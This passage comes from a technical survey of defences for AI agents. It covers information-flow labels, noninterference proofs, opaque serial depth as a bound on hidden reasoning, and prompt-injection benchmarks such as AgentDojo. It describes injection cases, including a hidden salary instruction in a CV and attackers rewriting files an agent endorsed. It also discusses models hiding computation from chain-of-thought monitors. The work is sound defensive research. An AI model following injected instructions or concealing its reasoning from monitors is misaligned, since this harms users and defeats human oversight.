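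Some of the labels are correct, because the payment depends on the invoice and "Paid today" reveals something about the statement. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined model calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that only 12–14% of the inputs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output. Most of the labels in these single calls were therefore correct. A long conversation that moves from invoices to birthdays probably contains more irrelevant material.

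### Keeping data out of the model's sight

The assistant can avoid label creep by not reading the data. Costa and colleagues build a planner, FIDES, that stores a tool's result under a variable name whenever adding it to the conversation would raise the label. The model sees only the name. Asked to forward three emails to a colleague, it can write

`send_message(to=colleague, message=#read_emails_0)`

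and ordinary software fills in the text. The decision to send the message stays trusted because no email influenced it, while the text keeps its own label, which the policy can check separately. LIO's sealed values work in the same way.

To get a summary, the planner passes the variable to a second model call that has no tools, and stores the answer in another variable. This dual-model pattern stops working when the next action depends on what the data contains. For example, if the owner asks the assistant to do today's tasks from her to-do list, the planner has to find out what those tasks are.

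Costa and colleagues therefore also record how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a policy may allow it where it would forbid free text. A whole number of dollars from 0 to 500 carries just under nine bits, so the assistant could take the amount from the plumber's invoice and the recipient from the owner's address book. A dishonest plumber could still ask for $500 but could not redirect the money.

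### Estimating which inputs mattered

The other response to label creep is to let the model read everything and then drop the labels of inputs that made no difference. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. Run the model on all the documents and keep its answer.
2. For each less restrictive label, take only the documents at or below that label and measure how likely the model would be to give the same answer from them.
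3. Choose a label for which the answer remains nearly as likely.
4. Run the model again on those documents alone, and return the new answer with the new label.

In one example, the user asks for the population of New York City, and the search returns a trusted page and an untrusted page. The trusted page is enough to answer the question, so the system drops the untrusted one and labels the answer as trusted. The final step keeps the text of a dropped document out of the answer even if the estimate of influence is wrong.

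They tested this with Llama 2 models. In 20 short agent conversations where a better label was possible, the system found it in 17 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 19 with the 70-billion-parameter model. On questions about news articles, the smaller model improved the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible. But in 23% of the cases where it relaxed the label, it had dropped an article needed for the correct answer.

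So the method gives up some answers and needs extra model calls, up to one for each possible label. An attacker can add distracting documents that keep the label from improving. The method also leaks information in a way that Siddiqui and colleagues do not discuss. The new answer's text depends only on the documents kept, but the choice of which to keep depends on all of them. Suppose a public notice gives a rent of $900 and a secret contract gives the true rent. If the contract also has $900, the answer is labeled public and the assistant can email it. If the contract has $1,200, the answer will probably change, and the label stays secret. Anyone who sees whether the email arrives learns whether the two documents agree. Choosing the label before the model reads the contract would remove this leak, and Siddiqui and colleagues suggest doing this as a shortcut when the system knows in advance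 which label it needs.

Other methods estimate influence and drop labels without running the model again. This takes less computation, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate. Štorek and colleagues measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move when they slightly change its internal representation of a passage. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction scores 82 bits of influence on the recommendation, against 27 for the employer's hiring criteria and 16 for the neutral text. They prove that their measure does not understate influence for small changes around the given prompt, but an attacker can make large changes.

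Xu and colleagues prove that a weak signal can never show that an input was irrelevant. Their counterexample is a single attention head, the component of a network that decides how much weight one position gives to others. It attends to an input u with weight

1 / (1 + e^(−20u)).

At u = −1 the weight is about 0.000000002, so the head seems to ignore the input. But at u = 1 the weight is almost 1, and the output flips. At u = −1, then, the input determined the output by making its own weight tiny, much as the skipped assignment to `b` did in the earlier program. No input that mattered had such a small weight in their data, but the architecture doesn't rule it out.

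They therefore offer a statistical guarantee. Their tool learns from labelled examples which inputs a model uses. They set its threshold by conformal calibration, the method Ray used for judges. The tool missed about 1% of real influences and removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. As with Ray's judges, the guarantee does not hold against attackers who choose unusual inputs.

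### A noninterference proof for agents

Garby and colleagues show that full noninterference is possible for agents that write and run their own code. In their small programming language, LLMbda, every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The conversation's label is the join of the labels on everything sent to it. A program can clear the conversation, or copy it, use the copy for one question and then discard the copy. This lets an agent read a suspicious email in a temporary copy, so that only the returned value carries the label "untrusted".

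One of their examples attempts the same leak through a branch, using the model's memory instead of a variable. The program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks the model for x. The interpreter stops the run at the message inside the branch, because a secret condition would determine what enters a public conversation.

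Since a model's replies are partly random, the theorem has to compare probabilities. For each observer, a run gives a probability to each result the observer might see, and these may add up to less than 1 because some runs never finish. Call two such sets of probabilities μ and ν compatible if there is a third, ω, with total at most 1 and

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every result q.

The theorem states that if two starting points look the same to an observer, their results are compatible for that observer. Suppose a program prints "yes" with probability 0.9 for one secret and "no" with probability 0.9 for another, and otherwise never finishes. The probabilities in ω would then have to total at least 1.8, so the theorem rules the program out. If a program instead always prints "yes" for one secret, and for another prints "yes" half the time and otherwise runs forever, the results are compatible,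 with ω giving "yes" probability 1. The leak is never larger than the average probability of not finishing, and if every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be equal.

The proof constructs ω from a hypothetical interpreter that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes too secret for the observer, and returns an empty value instead. This interpreter behaves identically for both secrets because it never reads them. It also finishes at least as often as the real one, so its probabilities are at least as large. The proof leaves the model's reply probabilities unspecified, so it covers any weights. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof and the core of the interpreter that calls the model, but not the network connection to the model. The theory also treats tools and data sources as part of the program, although real banks and mailboxes are separate from it.

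Some tasks require acting on untrusted data, so LLMbda includes an `endorse` operation that relabels a value as trusted. For example, an agent might have a model sort an untrusted email into one of eight categories and then endorse the category, which lets an attacker influence three bits. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets, although it weakens integrity by design.

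An agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. The tests used three models and 16 tasks, with nine attacks on each task and three repetitions. The agent first rehearses each plan in a simulated bank, because error messages from a failed real attempt could carry untrusted data into the next plan. For about two thirds of the task and attack pairs, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include, so those runs provide little evidence about labels. Both successful attacks involved a request to read a file and pay as it instructed, where the attacker had replaced the file's contents and the agent had endorsed the file.

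Without attacks, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs with each of two models and 31 with the third, while CaMeL completed 18 of 48 with its policy checks on. When Garby and colleagues removed `endorse`, the file attack failed, but completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. When the owner asks the agent to follow a file, the file's contents become instructions, so no labelling scheme can separate what the owner wanted followed from what an attacker has rewritten.

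### Influence through meaning and memory

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that tracking designed for ordinary programs fails for language models. They give three cases:

- A model paraphrases a confidential patient note in a report, so no phrase from the note survives.
- A poisoned search result makes an agent call a different tool, which sends its research to an attacker's address.
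- An agent stores a financial forecast in its memory, and days later a new session retrieves it and puts it in a report.

Their tool, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's log after the run. It compares texts by meaning, asks a model whether the agent would have acted the same way without the suspect data, and stores labels alongside remembered content. They compared it with their version of FIDES on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built. In half of the scenarios, data from a risky source influences a sensitive action. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found.

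| Test | FIDES baseline (F1) | NeuroTaint (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| TaintBench | 0.522 | 0.928 |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| ToolEmu, 79 injection cases | 0.760 | 0.760 |

The baseline missed 92 of the 200 real cases on TaintBench, but these misses are failures of the implementation rather than the theory. Under the join rule, anything a model writes after reading the patient note is secret, however it is worded, and any choice of tool it makes after reading the poisoned page is untrusted. Cai and colleagues describe their baseline as looking for known paths from one tool to another, whereas FIDES labels each call with the label of the conversation that produced it. The baseline raised no alarms in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which suggests that it did not recognise their tools. The memory case is a weakness if a system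 discards labels at the end of a session, but the theory requires stored data to keep its labels.

The baseline's 106 false alarms point to a problem in the theory itself. If the risky data reached the model before the sensitive action in every scenario, the join rule would raise an alarm in all 400. It would find every real case, but half its alarms would be false, for an F1 of 0.67. NeuroTaint scores higher because it trades some missed cases for fewer false alarms. It missed 13 of the 200 real cases, and it reports cases only after the agent has acted, so it can help an investigator but cannot provide a bound.

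FIDES also guarantees less than noninterference for secret data. Costa and colleagues judged noninterference too restrictive for their planner and proved a weaker guarantee, which covers the copying of secret data but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions.

### Releasing secrets on purpose

Noninterference forbids many information flows that people want. A login page that replies "wrong password" reveals something about the password, and an accountant cannot file a tax return without seeing the income. Systems therefore need declassification, a deliberate step that lowers the secrecy label of some value. Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands sorted proposals for declassification by what a program may release, who may release it, and where in the system and when the release may happen.

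A program can reveal private information through a release its owner has allowed. Suppose the owner lets her assistant tell the landlord the total of a list of payments, but not the individual amounts. If a planted instruction gets the assistant to shorten the list to one payment, the total reveals that amount. Robust declassification prevents this by requiring that untrusted data not influence whether something is released or what is released. Free text written by a model is especially hard to release safely. Even if the owner reads and approves an email, a model that has seen her tax return could in principle convey information from it through its choice of words. A form letter with one blank for the total leaves much less room for this.

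Butler Lampson had described the wider problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a program that someone else wrote, and wants to be sure the program does not leak it. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the bill for the service is a legitimate output and its amount may depend on the data. Lampson also identified covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information, such as the load a program places on a shared computer.

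An agent's reply time may depend on a secret, and so may whether it finishes. A proof covers such effects only if its model of the system includes them. Costa and colleagues leave timing out, and the LLMbda theorem permits leaks through termination. These leaks are small in a single run but can add up if other software keeps restarting the agent. Lampson's remedy was to make the program's visible effects match the customer's specification, even if that meant slowing it down. An assistant that always replied after exactly ten minutes would reveal nothing by its timing, as long as every task finished by then.

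## Proofs, calculations and tests on network depth

The guarantees so far treat the network as a black box and limit the software around it. Other proofs rely on the network's architecture and hold for any weights. They concern how many steps, each depending on the one before, the network can carry out before it has to output an intermediate result.

### One pass as a circuit

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from earlier positions, a step called attention, and then processes the result separately. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one. This process is called a forward pass. A longer prompt has more positions, which the hardware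 processes in parallel, but it goes through the same number of layers.

We can therefore draw a forward pass as a circuit, which is a set of gates connected without loops. Each gate computes a simple function of its inputs. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output. A single circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a method for all inputs needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such a family can solve under the following conditions:

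- The depth stays below some constant, however large n becomes.
- The size grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority, and each may read any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

Circuits with majority gates can count in a few steps, so TC⁰ includes multiplying and dividing long numbers and sorting lists.

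Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that any function a transformer computes in one forward pass is in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and that each number inside the network has O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times the logarithm of the input length n. For an input of 131,072 tokens, log₂ n is 17, so the limit might be 17 bits, 34 bits or another fixed multiple of 17. The result holds for any weights, because they appear only as constants in the circuit that simulates the transformer.

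*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) relaxes the assumption about bits and reaches the same class even for levels of precision far beyond what is practical. Real hardware usually stores each number in a fixed number of bits, such as 16, however long the input is. Under that assumption, a 2024 theorem by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues places a forward pass in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits cannot determine whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

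Merrill and Sabharwal link the limit to parallelism, the property that makes transformers practical to train at very large scale. The hardware can process all positions of a text at once, but a computation that finishes in a few parallel rounds cannot contain a long chain of dependent steps. They expect any architecture that scales this way to have similar limits.

### A task that seems to need more depth

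Take five cards in a row, A B C D E, and a long list of moves that rearrange them. Move p takes the third card and puts it in front of the first two, so the row becomes C A B D E. Move q does the same to the last three cards. The order of the moves matters:

- p and then q gives C A E B D.
- q and then p gives E A B C D.

Each move is a permutation, and finding the final row means multiplying all the permutations on the list. Moves like these can produce 60 different rows, and the corresponding permutations form a group called A₅.

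A clock hand with 60 positions and a list of turns is different, because the order of the turns doesn't matter. A circuit can add them all up at once and take the remainder after dividing by 60, which TC⁰ allows. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for the cards. Carrying out the moves one at a time takes n steps. Combining neighbouring moves in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes only three rounds for eight moves and seven for 128. But the number of rounds still grows with n, so a circuit of constant depth cannot complete them all when n is large.

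NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the card problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so it lies outside TC⁰ if and only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Complexity theorists generally believe that they do, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) still lists the question as open. The claim that a pass cannot multiply a long list of permutations therefore depends on a conjecture, even though it is proved that a pass lies in TC⁰.

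### Writing, rereading and memory

A model can get past this limit by writing down intermediate results. To produce T tokens, it makes T passes, and each pass can use all the tokens from earlier ones. With the cards, the model can write down the row after every move. A single pass can easily work out each new row from just the previous row and the next move. The text a model writes this way before answering is called its chain of thought.

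If we also give the model a memory outside the network, the combined system can compute anything that a Turing machine can. Dale Schuurmans proved this in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) for an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. A model that can read only a limited amount of text has finitely many possible inputs, so on its own it cannot work with data of unlimited size. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM to a memory that stores pieces of text under names. Simple software fetched each prompt, filled in stored values and saved the model's answers.

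The prompts made the model follow the rule table of a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine. Schuurmans chose one with 15 states and two symbols, so the model only had to handle 30 combinations of state and symbol correctly. The model needed no further training, and the surrounding software was too simple to be universal on its own.

A limit on the model therefore does not limit the whole system, just as LOOP programs lose their limit when something keeps restarting them. No procedure can determine, for every set of prompts and stored data, whether the loop around the model will ever end. An assistant that can read and write files on its owner's computer is already close to Schuurmans's arrangement, except that the disk is finite.

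The limit on a single pass still matters for the whole system, because a long chain of reasoning leaves a written trace if only text is carried from one call to the next.

### Counting steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this observation into a number, the opaque serial depth. They first define the depth of a network that computes a function f:

Depth(f) = the smallest value, over all allowed circuits C that compute f, of the length of the longest path in C.

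Taking the smallest value excludes wasted steps from the measure. A network that adds zero to a number a thousand times has a long path, but a shallow circuit computes the same function. The size of the allowed circuits must stay below a polynomial in the number of weights, because otherwise a giant table listing the answer for every input would count as a shallow circuit. In one step, a circuit may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition or multiplication, or apply a function to one number.

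The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as the tokens of the prompt and the chain of thought. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch of computation from readable points to the next readable point.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably infeasible. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's layout provides such a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden layers use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

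| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add the results | Apply ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Each unit in the first hidden layer receives only one number, so it needs no addition. Each later unit receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and can add them in two steps by calculating a + b and c + d at the same time and then adding the two sums. The total depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

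Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3. For the version with 1 billion parameters, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At 32,768 tokens the logarithm is 15, which gives the 4,490 mentioned earlier. For the version with 27 billion parameters, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, or 11,662 at 131,072 tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps in the small model and 20 in the large one. The large model has 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth, because much of its extra size makes the layers wider, which adds more parallel work than dependent steps.

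They also wrote a program that reads a model's code and calculates a bound in seconds. For Gemma 3, the program's bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses some ways of merging steps.

### Architectures with longer hidden chains

Opaque serial depth can change greatly when a model can pass information forward without turning it into text. The table gives the growth rates from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where L is the number of layers, D the width of the network and T the number of tokens. The last column shows their values for L = 60, D = 4,096 and T = 131,072, leaving out constant factors, so these values are useful only for comparing rows.

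| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) | 1,740 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1.6 million |
| Transformer with H hidden reasoning steps | H × L × (log T + log D) | 1.7 million for H = 1,000 |
| Any model with a hidden memory | No bound from L, T and D | None |

A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next, so a chain of dependent steps can run through the whole text without appearing in it. In latent reasoning, the model feeds the list of numbers from its last layer back in as the next input, instead of sampling a token and feeding that in. After 1,000 such steps, it has run through its layers 1,000 times without producing any text.

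A hidden memory stores lists of numbers that the model can read in later conversations. The model can add more processing each time it reads and rewrites an entry, so the chain of computation behind that entry can grow for as long as the system is in use. Counting the writes would give a bound, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to reassure anyone. If the memory contains readable notes instead, it adds nothing to the opaque serial depth.

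Developers can also run a transformer's layers several times before it produces a token, a design called a looped transformer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used this method in part of its Astra model. Two runs through 60 layers have the same depth as one run through 120, but a developer can increase the number of runs without adding weights.

### What counts as readable text

These figures mean little until someone decides which points are readable. To judge this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether a monitor can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and looking at what training optimised the text for. A model that has learned to imitate human writing will probably use words in roughly their usual sense, though heavy training for correct answers could weaken this tendency.

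Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, build a definition on the history of the training. They work mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and want a figure that a company can calculate before it trains a model. An output counts as readable if it meets these requirements:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating media that people understand, which may include code, images and audio as well as prose.
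- It consists only of tokens that already had a meaning from that stage, apart from a few with a fixed purpose, such as marking the end of a text.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

Lists of numbers from inside the network therefore don't count, and neither do new tokens that acquire their meaning during later training. The last requirement closes the loophole of training a model to encode its hidden states as strings of ordinary words and then decode them.

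The definition deliberately counts an ordinary model's chain of thought as readable even if training for correct answers gradually turns it into gibberish, so the calculated depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because legibility is hard to measure and impossible to know in advance, and they recommend testing it separately. Text that passes between agents also counts as readable, so a team of agents that communicate in words has the same opaque depth as one pass through one model.

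Their circuits use gates that compute any function of two 32-bit values, and may contain up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. For the transformer in the earlier table, this comes to 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the width adds only 240 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps by their calculation, and the figure has grown slowly over recent years. Even fairly small latent-reasoning models would go far beyond it.

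The measure can also be misleadingly high. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their definition, because the model includes a procedure with many dependent steps but very little arithmetic. But they find Kimi-K3's high figure somewhat concerning, since it comes from layers that pass a state along the text.

### One network, two very different depths

A calculation for Google's DiffusionGemma shows how much can depend on the choice of readable points. The model starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block. After each revision, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that is the average of the vectors for possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

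Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated upper bounds for 48 revisions and a text of about 256,000 tokens:

| Model and assumption | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, if only the finished text is readable | 608,016 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between revisions are also readable | 23,571 |
| Gemma 4 26B, the corresponding model that writes one token at a time | 21,235 |

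DiffusionGemma therefore has either 28.6 or 1.1 times the depth of the ordinary model, with the same weights. It usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the larger figure to about a third of its value.

To find out which assumption is more reasonable, Engels and colleagues restricted what the model could pass on. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science when they kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position, and also when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. Most of the tokens above 3% were the word that finally appeared at that position, a word that appeared nearby, or something similar in meaning. The eight-token version contained many unrelated words, because the model often gives one token nearly all the probability and the other seven are then arbitrary.

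These tests support treating the states as readable in this model, but they don't show whether similar states in other models are readable. Engels and colleagues warn that different training, such as extensive reinforcement learning on final answers, could make the same kind of state much harder to understand. On a plain reading of Sheffield and colleagues' requirements, a blend of several tokens' vectors would not count as readable, so the larger figure would apply.

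The figures for Gemma 4 also show that upper bounds are a poor basis for ranking designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had calculated a depth of 4,096 for a sample mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some parts of the network. Their program gave 11,268 for a conventional Gemma 3 model with a similar number of active weights, and they concluded that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth. But Gemma 4 26B, also a mixture-of-experts model, has a bound of 21,235, well above the 13,750 for the larger, conventional Gemma 4 31B. Both figures come from the models' code, so the difference may be partly due to how much each bound overestimates depth.

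### What a model can do without its chain

He and colleagues prove a limit that applies after training is over. Suppose a model writes a chain of thought, and software then replaces the chain with dots, random tokens or a restatement of the question. The model has to answer from the replacement. The steps that can still affect the answer are the ones that produced the replacement, which didn't use the chain, and one final pass. Together they form a circuit of constant depth. The accuracy therefore cannot exceed the best accuracy that such a circuit can achieve on the task, which He and colleagues call the task's ceiling:

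accuracy without the content of the chain ≤ ceiling of the task.

This ceiling holds for every transformer that meets Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions, however it was trained. Extra dots cannot get a model past it either, because their content is fixed in advance. They give the network more positions to work on in parallel, but no additional steps that build on the results of earlier ones.

For the cards, a random guess is right one time in 60. If a slightly stronger form of the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ holds, a model without its chain of thought can track n random moves with accuracy of at most 1/60 + n⁻ᵏ, for any fixed k, once n is large enough. On long lists, it could then do almost no better than guess. If the network's numbers have a fixed number of bits, a similar result holds without any conjecture. In that case, the maximum accuracy at telling whether a random string contains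 an odd number of ones approaches one half as the string gets longer.

He and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained from scratch, most with four layers. Models that wrote down the row after each move were right every time, for lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written rows, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. The result was similar after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

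This drop alone does not show that the task needs a chain. The same models also fell to chance accuracy on the clock problem, where the ceiling is 100% and models trained without a chain scored perfectly at 128 turns. A model that has learned to read its answer from a chain may have no other method, even if a shallow circuit could solve the task.

The models that never had a chain provide better evidence about depth. He and colleagues gave them the correct row after every move during training, so that they had every opportunity to learn the task. In a single pass, the models could reliably follow about eight moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Doubling the layers therefore roughly quadrupled the number of moves, while giving the network longer lists did not increase it.

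Even these results depend on training as well as architecture. On another group of 60 permutations, a shallow circuit can solve the problem completely, but models trained without a chain got only a quarter of the answers right at 128 moves. In another experiment, models wrote down the row only after every k moves, and they did no better than guessing unless k was 1. A four-layer network can follow about 30 moves in one pass after more detailed training, so small values of k should have been within its capacity.

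### Removing the chain from larger models

He and colleagues also edited the chains of thought of four open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for school students. After each edit, the model had to answer immediately.

| Test | Models | Accuracy lost when filler replaced the chain |
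|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | All four | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-32B | 0.82 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 0.69 |

A loss of 0.82 means 82 more wrong answers per 100 problems. On MATH-500, the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems without their chains, and the largest model solved the most.

Nobody knows the highest score a model could reach on these benchmarks in one pass, so the losses measure how much the models relied on their chains, not how many of the problems require one. For example, without their chains, the large models also dropped to guessing on a version of the clock problem written in words, although one pass could in principle solve it.

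Other edits suggest that the model often takes its answer from text already in the chain. When Qwen3-32B had only the first half of its chain on AIME 2024, it answered 33% of the problems correctly, and the correct answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. With three quarters of the chain, the figures were 60% and 68%. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points on any model and benchmark, probably because one of the sentences still stated the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as removing the chain.

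These results fit another theorem in the same paper. The model needs only one more pass to produce the final answer after the chain ends, so a shallow circuit must be able to compute that answer from the question and the chain. Any serial work too long for one pass has to happen while the model is writing the chain.

But the theorems do not require the chain of thought to be honest or readable, so they would apply equally to a model that wrote in a private code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that transformers can hide a computation undetectably in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that training a model to do this would eventually succeed. In the tests they cite, models that needed a chain of thought for a task struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how a model trained for concealment would perform.

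The theorems also allow the chain to consist of hidden vectors instead of tokens. A fixed number of latent reasoning steps has the same limit as a single pass, but the limit no longer applies if the number of steps can grow with the problem. Longer problems require more dependent steps, but the proof does not require those steps to be readable by people.

### How much fits into one pass

The TC⁰ results describe what happens when inputs grow and the network stays the same. For any single input length, a large enough circuit can contain a table of all the answers, so the theorems do not identify a length at which a particular model must fail. Combining permutations in pairs takes only 17 rounds for a list of 131,072. A network with several dozen layers might have enough layers for that many rounds, although the eight-layer networks handled only about 110 moves after training.

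The same uncertainty applies to opaque serial depth. The smallest Gemma 3 model can carry out at most 4,490 dependent steps per token, but nobody knows how much planning fits into them. Complexity theory gives some reason to expect a limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the problem of choosing the best actions when outcomes are partly random. Ordinary computers can solve it in a reasonable time, but under widely believed conjectures, circuits of depth proportional to log n cannot, where n is the size of the problem. This again concerns problems of growing size, whereas working out that a payment will attract less attention among ten similar ones may take very few steps.

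Models can also make better use of the depth they have. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes and lower perplexity in the base model both improve a model's reasoning without a written chain of thought. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the base model is the network before it learns to act as an assistant. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a LessWrong forum post by draganover, collects further evidence that low perplexity correlates strongly with this unwritten reasoning. Better training can lower perplexity without adding layers, so a model's unwritten reasoning can improve from one version to the next while the calculated bound on its depth stays the same.

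In the form used at the start, the depth bound rules out only a chain of more than D dependent steps without readable text in between. It helps an account owner only if a harmful plan would need more than D steps and someone reads the text in time to intervene. It doesn't restrict the output itself, so payments still need a gate.

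## Experiments on agents confined by types, labels and gates

A proof can show that a gate or type system stops every forbidden payment, but it can't show how much work the agent can still do. That depends on the tasks people set and on how well the model performs under the restrictions. Researchers therefore build confined agents and test them on benchmarks, with and without attacks.

### AgentDojo

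Most of these experiments use AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank account and a company's Slack chat. Costa and colleagues count 97 user tasks in it, such as paying a bill or summarising some messages. It also contains injection tasks, which are things an attacker wants the agent to do. The benchmark hides the attacker's instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent reads while working for the user. Within each setting, it pairs every user task with every injection task, so Slack's 21 user tasks and five injection tasks make 105 pairs.

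After each run, ordinary code checks the agent's answer and the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. This gives two measures, the share of tasks completed and the share of injections resisted. Both are necessary because an agent that never acts resists every injection.

### Separating the planner from the data

Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern for such attacks in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted data. The privileged model receives only the names of the variables that hold the results. An instruction hidden in an email can corrupt the quarantined model's summary, but it never reaches the privileged model.

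CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), extends this pattern. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program before anyone reads the data. A plan for paying the plumber might look like this:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
amount = ask_quarantined("What is the total?", invoice)
pay(address_book["plumber"], amount)
```

A special interpreter runs the program, records which sources each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. The policy could require the recipient to come from the owner's address book but let the amount come from the invoice. Text in the invoice cannot add a line to the program, but the agent also cannot make a new plan after seeing what the invoice contains. The interpreter accepts only a subset of Python, in which the model cannot define its own functions.

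*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives CaMeL's headline result as 77% of tasks completed, against 84% for an unprotected agent. Across six model configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. The choice of model can affect task completion more than the design does. In the figures that Odersky and colleagues take from the CaMeL paper, OpenAI's o4-mini completed 74.3% of the travel runs and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 1.4%. Both ran under the same restrictions, so most of this gap must come from how each model handled them. Attackers succeeded in one of 963 runs with o4-mini and in none with Gemini.

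### Hiding only what would taint the conversation

FIDES, the planner that hides a tool result only if showing it would raise the conversation's label, is less strict than CaMeL. The model may open a hidden variable, but doing so limits its later actions. Software checks the labels before each tool call. A payment may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. A message may go out under the same condition, or if every recipient is already allowed to read the information in it.

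Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The percentages below are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column comes from separate runs with attacks and leaves out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
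| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Hiding data stopped most attacks, and the policies stopped the rest. Without policies, the model could open a variable and then take any action. Hiding data also meant that the policies interfered less with the agent's tasks, since an ordinary agent with labels soon loses permission to act. On average, FIDES with policies completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model.

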